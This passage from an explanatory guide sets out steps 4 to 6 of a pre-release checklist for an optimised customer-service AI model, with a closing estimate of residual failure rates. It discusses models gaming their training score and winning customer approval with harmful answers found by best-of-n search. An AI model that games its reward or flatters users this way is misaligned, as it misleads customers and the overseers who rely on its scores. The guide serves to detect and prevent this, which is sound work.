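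4. **Find the peak again.** A pilot run saves copies at several strengths of optimisation, and independent judges and people compare them under the stopping rule. Gao and colleagues found the same peak for two sizes of policy, but those policies had learned from the same demonstrations. The company should not release an optimised version if none beats the unoptimised new model on fresh prompts.

5. **Search harder than customers will.** Staff read the winners of best-of-1,000, even if the released assistant will draw only one answer. A small pilot can miss a strategy that appears suddenly in a more capable system. A seriously harmful winner should stop the release until the company has corrected the score and repeated the search.

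6. **Run a small trial that measures more than approval.** The company checks whether customers' claims later succeed, as well as whether customers liked the answers. After OpenAI's experience, an unexplained objection from expert testers should also stop the release, even if customers are pleased. The old version stays ready so that the company can restore it quickly.

A system that passes all six checks can still cause rare harm. If 3,000 test answers contain no serious failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious failures is below about 1 in 1,000 for questions like those in the test. At a million answers a day, that rate could still mean up to about 1,000 serious failures daily. The company therefore also needs to limit the harm a wrong answer can do, for example by having a person confirm any promise to pay a claim.
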